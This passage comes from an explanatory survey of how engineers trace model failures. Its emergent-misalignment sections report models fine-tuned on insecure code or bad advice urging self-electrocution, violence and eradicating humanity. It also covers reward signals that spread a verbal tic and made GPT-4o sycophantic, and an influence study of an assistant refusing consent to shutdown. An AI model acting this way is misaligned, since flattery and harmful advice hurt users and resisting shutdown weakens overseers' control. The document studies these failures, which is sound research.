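A second result casts doubt on the claim that the researchers had found the right layers in Phi-4. On held-out determinants, removing the sign direction from five layers they had identified lowered the lead by 0.19, while removing it from random sets of five lowered the lead by 2.70. Attribution was also misleading for attention heads. The head with the largest contribution in Phi-4 made almost no difference when they removed it. In Gemma, removing heads with no direct contribution did change the lead on integrals,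 because those heads act through later MLP blocks. The same caution applies here as in Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work. Phi-4's sign becomes visible at a definite depth, but that is weaker evidence of location than the preprint's title suggests.

### Networks that compensate for missing parts

McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had measured this kind of self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers run on the changed input.

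For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In an invented example, an attention layer adds 5 to the answer's logit. When the experimenter removes it, a later attention layer increases its contribution from 1 to 3, and a late MLP block that had been lowering the logit by 3 now lowers it by 1.5. The network has recovered 3.5 of the lost 5, or 70%, which is about what McGrath and colleagues measured at the middle layers. Both reactions occurred in the real model. The first is the Hydra effect proper. In the second, the MLP block seems to suppress the answer less when there is less to suppress.

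Earlier researchers had attributed such compensation to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to develop backups. The DeepMind model compensated even though it was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would have the same effect, but they did not test this. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, as confirmation of self-repair at scale.

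A related correction occurs even when nothing is removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution pointed partly opposite to the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 no relation. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pre-training.

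This correction does not explain why Agarwal and colleagues could not change the sign in Phi-4. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, before the sign appears, and Patrawala and colleagues found none in the Phi models. They found it in the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, where Agarwal and colleagues could change the sign. The correction matters more to an engineer tracing an error through the earlier layers, because one layer may write something that the next removes before it can affect the answer.

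## Models that turn harmful after narrow fine-tuning

Agarwal and colleagues could only guess where Qwen's preference for minus signs came from. Researchers who study emergent misalignment cause the failure themselves by fine-tuning a model, so they know which examples trigger it. They also have the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and can subtract one set from the other. This should make the failure unusually easy to trace.

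### Insecure code and unrelated harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. For example, some answers let attackers run their own commands on a database, and others gave too many people access to a file. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) point out in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws.

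After this training, GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

Betley's group had a language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, roughly how harmless it was, and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that, by this measure, 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt give rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Domingues and colleagues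 warn that such rates also depend on the scoring model and the thresholds, and that the usual scoring can count a general loss of ability as misalignment.

Betley's group also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code did not make it harmful, and neither did fine-tuning it on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control used the same kind of vulnerable code as the original experiment, so the flaws alone were not enough to make the model harmful.

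This is a good diagnosis at the level of training data, at least for GPT-4o, but it may not hold for every model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each version, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version.

### Looking for the change in the weights

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves as many numbers to explain as there were before. LoRA, the add-on technique that Bushnaq and colleagues used for comparison, keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains only a small correction:

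W after = W before + s · B · A

Here s is a fixed scale, and A and B are thin matrices. At rank one, A is a single row and B is a single column. A square matrix with 5,120 rows, the width of Qwen2.5-14B's residual stream, has about 26 million entries, but a rank-one correction to it needs only 10,240 numbers.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that still produced the effect, using datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's group produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with a rank-one correction to a single matrix. A 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

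A tiny, known change to the weights can make a model broadly harmful. The experimenter knows where the failure is because they chose in advance which matrix could change. Similarly, an engineer who plants a bug in one line of the checkout program knows where that bug is, but doesn't learn where a similar bug would normally arise.

Restricting fine-tuning to low-rank corrections can even determine whether the failure occurs. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using both low-rank corrections and full fine-tuning. With low-rank corrections, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, made a model from the same family broadly harmful.

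Weight Patching, which Sun and colleagues published in April 2026, can search a change that the experimenter has not confined beforehand. For each head, they copy the trained query and output matrices into the original model, and for each neuron the weights through which it receives its input and writes its output. They score each copy by how far it moves the activations towards a direction that stands for the behaviour:

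share restored = (similarity after copying − similarity in original) / (similarity in trained model − similarity in original)

Suppose the activations' similarity to this direction is 0.2 in the original model and 0.8 in the trained one. If copying one neuron from the trained model into the original raises the similarity to 0.35, that neuron reproduces a quarter of the difference.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on instruction following in Llama models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On a task that required answers in capital letters, patching activations mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights identified neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but copying them into the original model restored little of it. Copying the early neurons restored much more. The early neurons therefore seem to produce a signal,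 which the heads collect and pass on and later neurons turn into text.

No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set of the neurons could make performance collapse. The neurons were also partly specific to each instruction, so identifying those used for capital letters would only partly show which ones matter for other tasks.

Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-weight model took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient-based approximation took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact test. Sun and colleagues did not apply the method to emergent misalignment. Doing so could show whether the harmful behaviour also begins in weights that seem unimportant judging by the activations.

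### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, compared activations instead. They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects made it broadly harmful, as insecure code had, while correct advice did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make quick money.

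To see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in the model's middle layer while it processed pre-training text, which gave them 2.1 million directions to try to interpret. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the directions by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

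In ordinary text, the most effective direction activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them give fewer. In the models they examined, its activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Several of the other directions were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

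The toxic persona direction could provide an early warning. Models fine-tuned on a mix of good and bad examples became misaligned once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The direction was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the usual test still found no harmful answers.

Steering in both directions is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but one persona doesn't explain everything the models did. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. None of these patterns matched the effect of any single direction. Domingues and colleagues later found similar variety across eight open models and 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how often they deceived, discriminated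 or gave dangerous information.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it readily and had a copy of the model from just before a short period of fine-tuning.

### How far the direction is shared

Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025), used a simpler method to find a direction in an open model. They averaged the activations during misaligned answers and during aligned answers, then subtracted one average from the other. As Wang and colleagues report, adding this direction to an aligned model made it harmful, and removing it from many differently trained models made them less harmful. Directions taken from models trained on different data had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which suggests that training had changed much the same thing in all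 of them.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes how general this is. The datasets Turner's group had released all consist of advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The researchers then tried removing each direction from the model trained on bad medical advice.

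| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own direction | 1.30% |
| The direction from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Applying a direction from another model more than tripled the problem it was meant to fix, so an engineer couldn't safely assume that a direction found in one misaligned model would repair another.

Nadaf did find some overlap between code and advice, but he looked for it before any harmful fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B process the same answers twice, with the speaker described beforehand as dangerously reckless in one pass and carefully cautious in the other. He used the differences in the model's activations to derive a few directions for each of four subjects, including code. The four sets of directions overlapped far more than random sets would. He then used these directions in several experiments, each with its own comparison.

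| Intervention | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions instead | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Stop the weight updates from moving along the directions | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the directions to the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% |

The first and last rows support the idea that fine-tuning uses something already present in the model. But the intervention in the first row also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training examples. Nadaf couldn't tell whether he had removed a source of misalignment or the model's ability to represent any bad character. He is the work's only author, and he tested one model.

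### Undoing the damage

Retraining easily reverses the behaviour. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 small updates, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%.

The second repair probably left more of the original change in place. After longer retraining, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level within 180 updates. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues in which repaired models passed the standard tests but became harmful again when the prompt contained certain cues.

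Intervening on the direction is less reliable. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, removing a model's own direction after fine-tuning roughly halved the misaligned answers, from 21% to 10%. But steering away from the direction during training on bad medical advice raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%. This happened in three training runs, while steering in random directions caused no increase. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, as Nadaf explains, that training compensates for the steering.

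Nadaf tried to repair the weights themselves in three ways, and none worked. In one, he removed the part of the weight change that lay along his directions, which was 0.3% of the change, but this did not selectively reduce the broad misalignment. In another, he edited the matrices so that they could no longer write along the directions, but about 97% of the pattern formed again in the space he had cleared. He could also make the edited model harmful with the same amount of steering as before.

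Despite these failures, a different edit of the weights might still work. All three attempts translated the directions into weights in the same simple way, and the result overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than expected by chance. Nadaf had also identified weight directions in which the harmful fine-tuning was concentrated, but he did not try editing those after training. The behaviour clearly depends on certain directions in the activations, but nobody in these studies has shown which weights must change to remove it.

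### Why the change is broad

A model would fit a dataset of bad medical advice equally well whether it gave bad advice only about medicine or about everything. Researchers still disagree about why training so often produces the broader change.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making the bad examples more probable, but it also makes the model behave badly elsewhere. They obtained the same effect with reinforcement learning. Because the reward signal carries little information, they think this training probably uses a character the model can already represent.

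The teaching control suggests a related explanation, that the model treats the examples as evidence about their author. Unexplained flaws in code suggest that the author is careless or malicious, but a security course provides another reason for them. In a similar experiment, Drake and Eberstadt added text to the training prompts that made the bad behaviour unsurprising, a method called inoculation prompting. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero.

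Nadaf looked for signs of this inference in the first training update. An update on insecure code raised the probability of harmful answers, relative to harmless ones, more than an update on the same code with a teaching purpose. The difference was consistent but only about 7% as large as the effect the two updates shared. An update on ordinary, harmless conversations raised this relative probability even more. Most of the early increase therefore did not depend on the apparent intention behind the code.

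Another explanation is that training favors a broad solution over a narrow one. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that the broad solution has a lower loss, is more stable and has more influence on how the model processes pre-training text than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise describes their result as showing that training reaches the broad solution more easily. It also mentions a rival proposal, that fine-tuning releases harmful abilities which the weights had held in compressed form.

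Drake and Eberstadt's comparison complicates this, because the effects of full fine-tuning on insecure code stayed narrow. They think a malicious character is a useful shortcut when training can make only a small correction to the weights, but is unnecessary when it can adjust all of them. To explain why harmful behavior still spread after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, they have to add a second factor, which is how far the training examples lie from the test questions in the model's representations.

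Li, Dai and colleagues object that the spread of harmful behaviour is ordinary generalisation, predictable before fine-tuning. For each of 822 questions, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from their average on the training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that was simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so the researchers doubt that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil character.

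When the researchers presented the same training content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. This may partly explain why insecure code usually has a weaker effect than bad medical advice.

Their correlation is impressive but somewhat inflated, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a question, which could change the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. Knowing which questions a failure will affect also doesn't explain why the model represents bad medical advice and a question about making money as similar.

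Parts of these accounts could be true together. A malicious character might explain the kind of answers the model gives, and distance might explain which questions prompt them. But Domingues and colleagues note that each account is based on different models, data and training methods, so the existing results can't be used to choose between them.

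## Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

When ChatGPT began putting goblins into its metaphors, OpenAI did not know which training examples to suspect, unlike the researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code. Nobody had meant to teach it the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward signal used in reinforcement learning. The investigators found this cause by comparing texts and scores, without searching the weights.

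### From a verbal tic to a reward signal

In November 2025, soon after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

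A few months later GPT-5.4 brought an even bigger increase, and OpenAI looked again. ChatGPT offered its users a choice of personalities, one of which was called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Together, the two figures imply a very large difference in the rate of mentions:

Nerdy rate / rate elsewhere = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

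If the goblin mentions had come from an internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly. The Nerdy system prompt, a set of instructions that ChatGPT receives before the user's message, was an obvious possible cause because it included an instruction to use playful language. OpenAI thinks the prompt accounts for some of the mentions. But they seemed to become more frequent from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected that training was amplifying them.

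OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. It compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fairy tale may produce both goblins and high scores for unrelated reasons. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers with either word.

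OpenAI doesn't say how large the difference in scores was. The comparison also doesn't show whether answers scored higher because of the word "goblin" or because of something else in them, since answers that mention goblins are probably playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same answer again would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Either way, training on those scores would make goblins more common.

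The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet ChatGPT also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. To use invented numbers, a rise from 10 to 30 mentions per thousand answers with the prompt would match a rise from about 0.1 to 0.3 without it. The same weights produce the answers in both conditions, so an update that makes a word more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. Harmful behaviour spread from insecure code to other answers in a similar way.

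Fine-tuning could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI used some of the answers that models had written during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples. If those answers mention goblins, fine-tuning teaches the model to use the word more often, and more mentions appear in the next set of examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

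All this evidence was gathered after the training had already happened. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on a similar effect. A language model judged another model's answers, and a preference stated in one sentence of the judge's instructions could affect the model in training through the scores alone. The researchers then removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges, which was a few per cent of the reward's variance. In both settings where they tried this, the preference no longer carried over, although the model still learned the format of the answers. A small bias in a reward can therefore be enough to pass on a trait.

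### Repairs, and a model already in training

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less often. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This supports the diagnosis, because the Nerdy prompt can't explain the increase.

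Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex system prompt. Simon Willison (2026) quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are unmistakably relevant to the user's question. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, citing Ars Technica, says the ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions.

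Like steering, such an instruction suppresses a habit without changing the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want it to mention the creatures again.

The diagnosis is convincing but incomplete. OpenAI's account doesn't include a decisive test, which would be to train the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without. In *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, a personal blog post, Bogdanovici adds that OpenAI gave no absolute rates or confidence intervals and didn't say how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed. Without absolute rates, a rise of 175% could mean that the word went from 1 in 100,000 answers to 2.75 in 100,000, or from 1 in 100 to 2.75 in 100.

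### Why a countable word made the search easy

A program can find every "goblin" in any amount of text, with no judgement required. The same search worked on users' conversations, answers from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning examples, so the investigators could use one measurement at every stage. The word is also rare in ordinary answers, which makes an excess easy to see. Mentions of frogs took more work because someone had to decide which ones belonged in the answer.

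Few failures can be found by searching for a word, as the goblins could. Two flattering answers may share no unusual word, and an invented fact looks like a true one. To count such failures, researchers need people or another language model to judge each answer, so the count depends on the judge. The wrong minus signs in determinants were easy to detect in a model's answers because a program could compute the right value, but searching the training data for minus signs would return nearly every mathematical text.

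Even with these advantages, it took several months after the first check to find the cause. No benchmark score had dropped, and the search for "goblin" began because someone happened to notice the word.

### Several suspects at once

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a failure that was harder to count. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

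The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even when neither signal is faulty. Suppose, for example, that the total reward is w times the primary score plus (1 − w) times the feedback score.

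| Answer | Primary score | Feedback score | Total with w = 0.9 | Total with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The scores from each signal stay the same, but the change in weighting gives the flattering answer the highest combined score. An engineer who inspected either signal alone might find nothing wrong, since users tend to like agreeable answers.

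To find out which changes were responsible, OpenAI would have had to train models with different combinations of them. Three changes allow eight combinations, and comparing the resulting models would require a reliable measure of sycophancy, which OpenAI's release tests lacked. OpenAI released the update because its benchmarks looked good and most signals from a small user trial were positive, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its later account, OpenAI named more causes but still described this as an early assessment.

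OpenAI didn't need to explain the failure before fixing it. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old weights removes a new failure whatever its cause, but it also removes any improvements from the update.

### When the weights are not at fault

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problems to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models, though users could easily have suspected a change in the models themselves.

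The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August. After a routine change in how the servers shared the load, this rose to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The second fault, a wrong setting, occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that didn't fit, so the answer to an English question could have Thai characters in the middle.

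The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. To avoid nonsense, the program samples only from the most probable tokens. Some parts of the program computed probabilities with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different most probable tokens, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Engineers had patched one form of the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the patch. This exposed another bug that the patch had hidden, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

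That bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's engineers isolated the bug in a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on the specialised chips. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

Of the failures described so far, this is the most like the faulty discount line in the checkout program. But a server that drops the best token produces output much like that of a model whose weights have deteriorated. Running the same weights on other hardware can distinguish the two, and it takes far less work than searching the weights. The second and third faults, for instance, didn't affect Claude on other companies' platforms.

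Finding the causes still took until about 12 September, when Anthropic announced the finding in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The three faults overlapped and produced contradictory reports. Benchmarks missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

### Scoring every training example

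OpenAI could search its training data for a word, but finding the examples that led a model to place a landmark in the wrong city requires a more general method. The most direct one is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this is usually infeasible because each example requires a new training run.

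Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The derivation starts from weights θ\* that minimise J, the average loss over all N training examples. Now give one example z a little extra importance ε. The minimum moves by a small amount Δ, to a point where the total slope is zero again:

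∇J(θ\* + Δ) + ε · ∇L(z) ≈ 0

Here L(z) is the loss on the example, and ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight. The slope of J was zero at θ\*, so after a small step it is about H · Δ, where H is a table of curvatures called the Hessian. Solving for the step gives

Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

This is how the example moves the weights. To see what the move does to a particular output, multiply it by the gradient of a quantity f that measures that output. Per unit of ε, the result is

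influence of z on f = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ\*)

Setting ε to 1/N adds one copy of the example, and setting it to −1/N removes one. If f is the loss on the answer we are investigating, a negative influence means the example made the answer more likely.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which measures how the slope for one weight changes as the other changes. Its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. For example, a model might have two weights, with J having a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and ∇f equal to (−1, −1).

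| Training example | Its gradient | Influence | Influence without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | −0.3 | −3 |
| B | (0, −1) | −10 | −1 |

Example A has a larger gradient than example B, but it acts on a weight that strongly affects the other examples' loss, so the weight moves only a little. B moves its weight much further because that weight hardly affects their loss. Without the Hessian, an investigator would rank A above B and blame the wrong example.

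For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has (7 × 10⁹)² = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes per number, the weights take up 14 gigabytes, but the Hessian would fill 98 million one-terabyte drives, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it.

Grosse and colleagues therefore avoid building it. They need only the product of the inverse and one gradient. They compute this product once for each answer and reuse it for every training example. An older method, LiSSA, approximates the product in steps, often thousands, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. K-FAC is a faster approximation that ignores curvature between layers. Within each layer, it approximates the table using two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries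 with 34 million. EK-FAC, the version Grosse and colleagues used, then corrects the estimated curvature along each of the main directions. In their tests, it was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster.

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, a more basic problem that no approximation of the Hessian solves. Training of large models stops earlier, and their Hessian may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues use a related matrix that has no negative curvature and add a small number λ to its diagonal, a correction called damping. With these changes, the score approximates the effect of training a little more on the example while a penalty keeps the model's weights and outputs close to their present values. The researchers leave open how well that captures the original training.

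Their results suggest that most outputs can't be traced to one training example, because influence was generally spread over many passages. In one test, the researchers looked for the passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to a shutdown. For a model with 810 million weights, these passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, they included a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The researchers could search only a fraction of the training text.

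They also studied only pre-training, whereas the goblins came from later stages. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuned models, but it checked EK-FAC's accuracy on a tiny model with about 1.6 million weights in its attention and MLP blocks. Even a perfect score for every text might not have explained the goblins, because the scores could have pointed to Nerdy answers with goblins in them without showing why the reward favoured those answers.

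### Do the scores find the right examples?

One way to check whether a method can find the cause of a failure is to cause the failure deliberately. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b on 20 harmful answers mixed with harmless ones. Fine-tuning on harmless answers alone left the models safe, so the harmful ones clearly made them unsafe. The researchers then ranked the training examples for harmful outputs, using three influence methods and a simpler one that looks for training examples with similar activations. They measured how often the top-ranked example was one of the 20.

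| Harmful share of the data | Influence methods, Llama | Influence methods, Mistral | Similar activations, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 82.5–92.5% | 97.5–100% |
| 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 7.5–35.0% | 97.5–98.3% |
| 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |

Since 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, random guessing would be right 8% of the time, and on Llama the influence methods did worse than that. In a real investigation, harmful examples would usually make up much less than 8% of the data.

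Li, Zhao and colleagues give several reasons why influence functions failed. In large models, damping can outweigh the information in the Hessian, so the method does little more than compare gradients. They also argue that changes in the weights are a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far. That argument is weaker, since influence functions account for the direction of a change as well as its size. The researchers did not test EK-FAC.

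Matching activations worked well here because the harmful training examples resembled the harmful output. It might also find the training examples that led ChatGPT to mention goblins. It would probably be less useful when the cause doesn't resemble the effect, as when training on insecure code leads a model to give dangerous advice.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a stricter test with small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on the full text and a second on the same text after deleting all the sentences they could find with a certain property. They kept only the cases that the first model had learned and the second had not, then ranked the training sentences by how much more they influenced the right answer than a wrong alternative. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the target property. For reflexives such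 as "himself", at most 30% did, while a keyword search scored 100%.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For the model trained on Wikipedia, the sentences K-FAC ranked highest mostly mentioned only one part. Those sentences may still be relevant, because a model may guess "France" partly from how often the word occurs. The Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported right, and after retraining without the supporting sentences, it failed on only 261 of them. Some of the remaining facts may have survived because the filter missed a few sentences, but others probably didn't depend on a small set of examples.

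The problem seems to persist in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues, which used EK-FAC to rank training documents by their influence on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Investigators can also get different answers from different methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Scores agreed moderately well between methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, but agreement between methods that use different kinds, such as gradients and word overlap, was low and depended on the task.

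Attribution is therefore safest for identifying suspicious training examples, which retraining can then test. Retraining without a whole group of them takes one run instead of one for each example, but it still requires a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checked its attributions this way, using about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single graphics chip.

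## Sudden jumps in training loss

In the largest training runs, engineers can rarely afford to retrain a model to test the suspected cause of a problem, and they often have to fix the problem before anyone can explain it. One common problem is the loss spike, a sudden jump in the number that training should reduce.

At each step of training, the program adjusts the weights using one batch of text. The training loss is an average over all the tokens in the batch:

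loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the right token)

The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and of the records it keeps between steps, so that training can resume from there.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open language models, describes loss spikes in detail. The largest model has 375 billion weights and processed 33.5 million tokens per training step. In one spike, its loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, so the typical probability it gave the right token fell from about 41% to 0.5%. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

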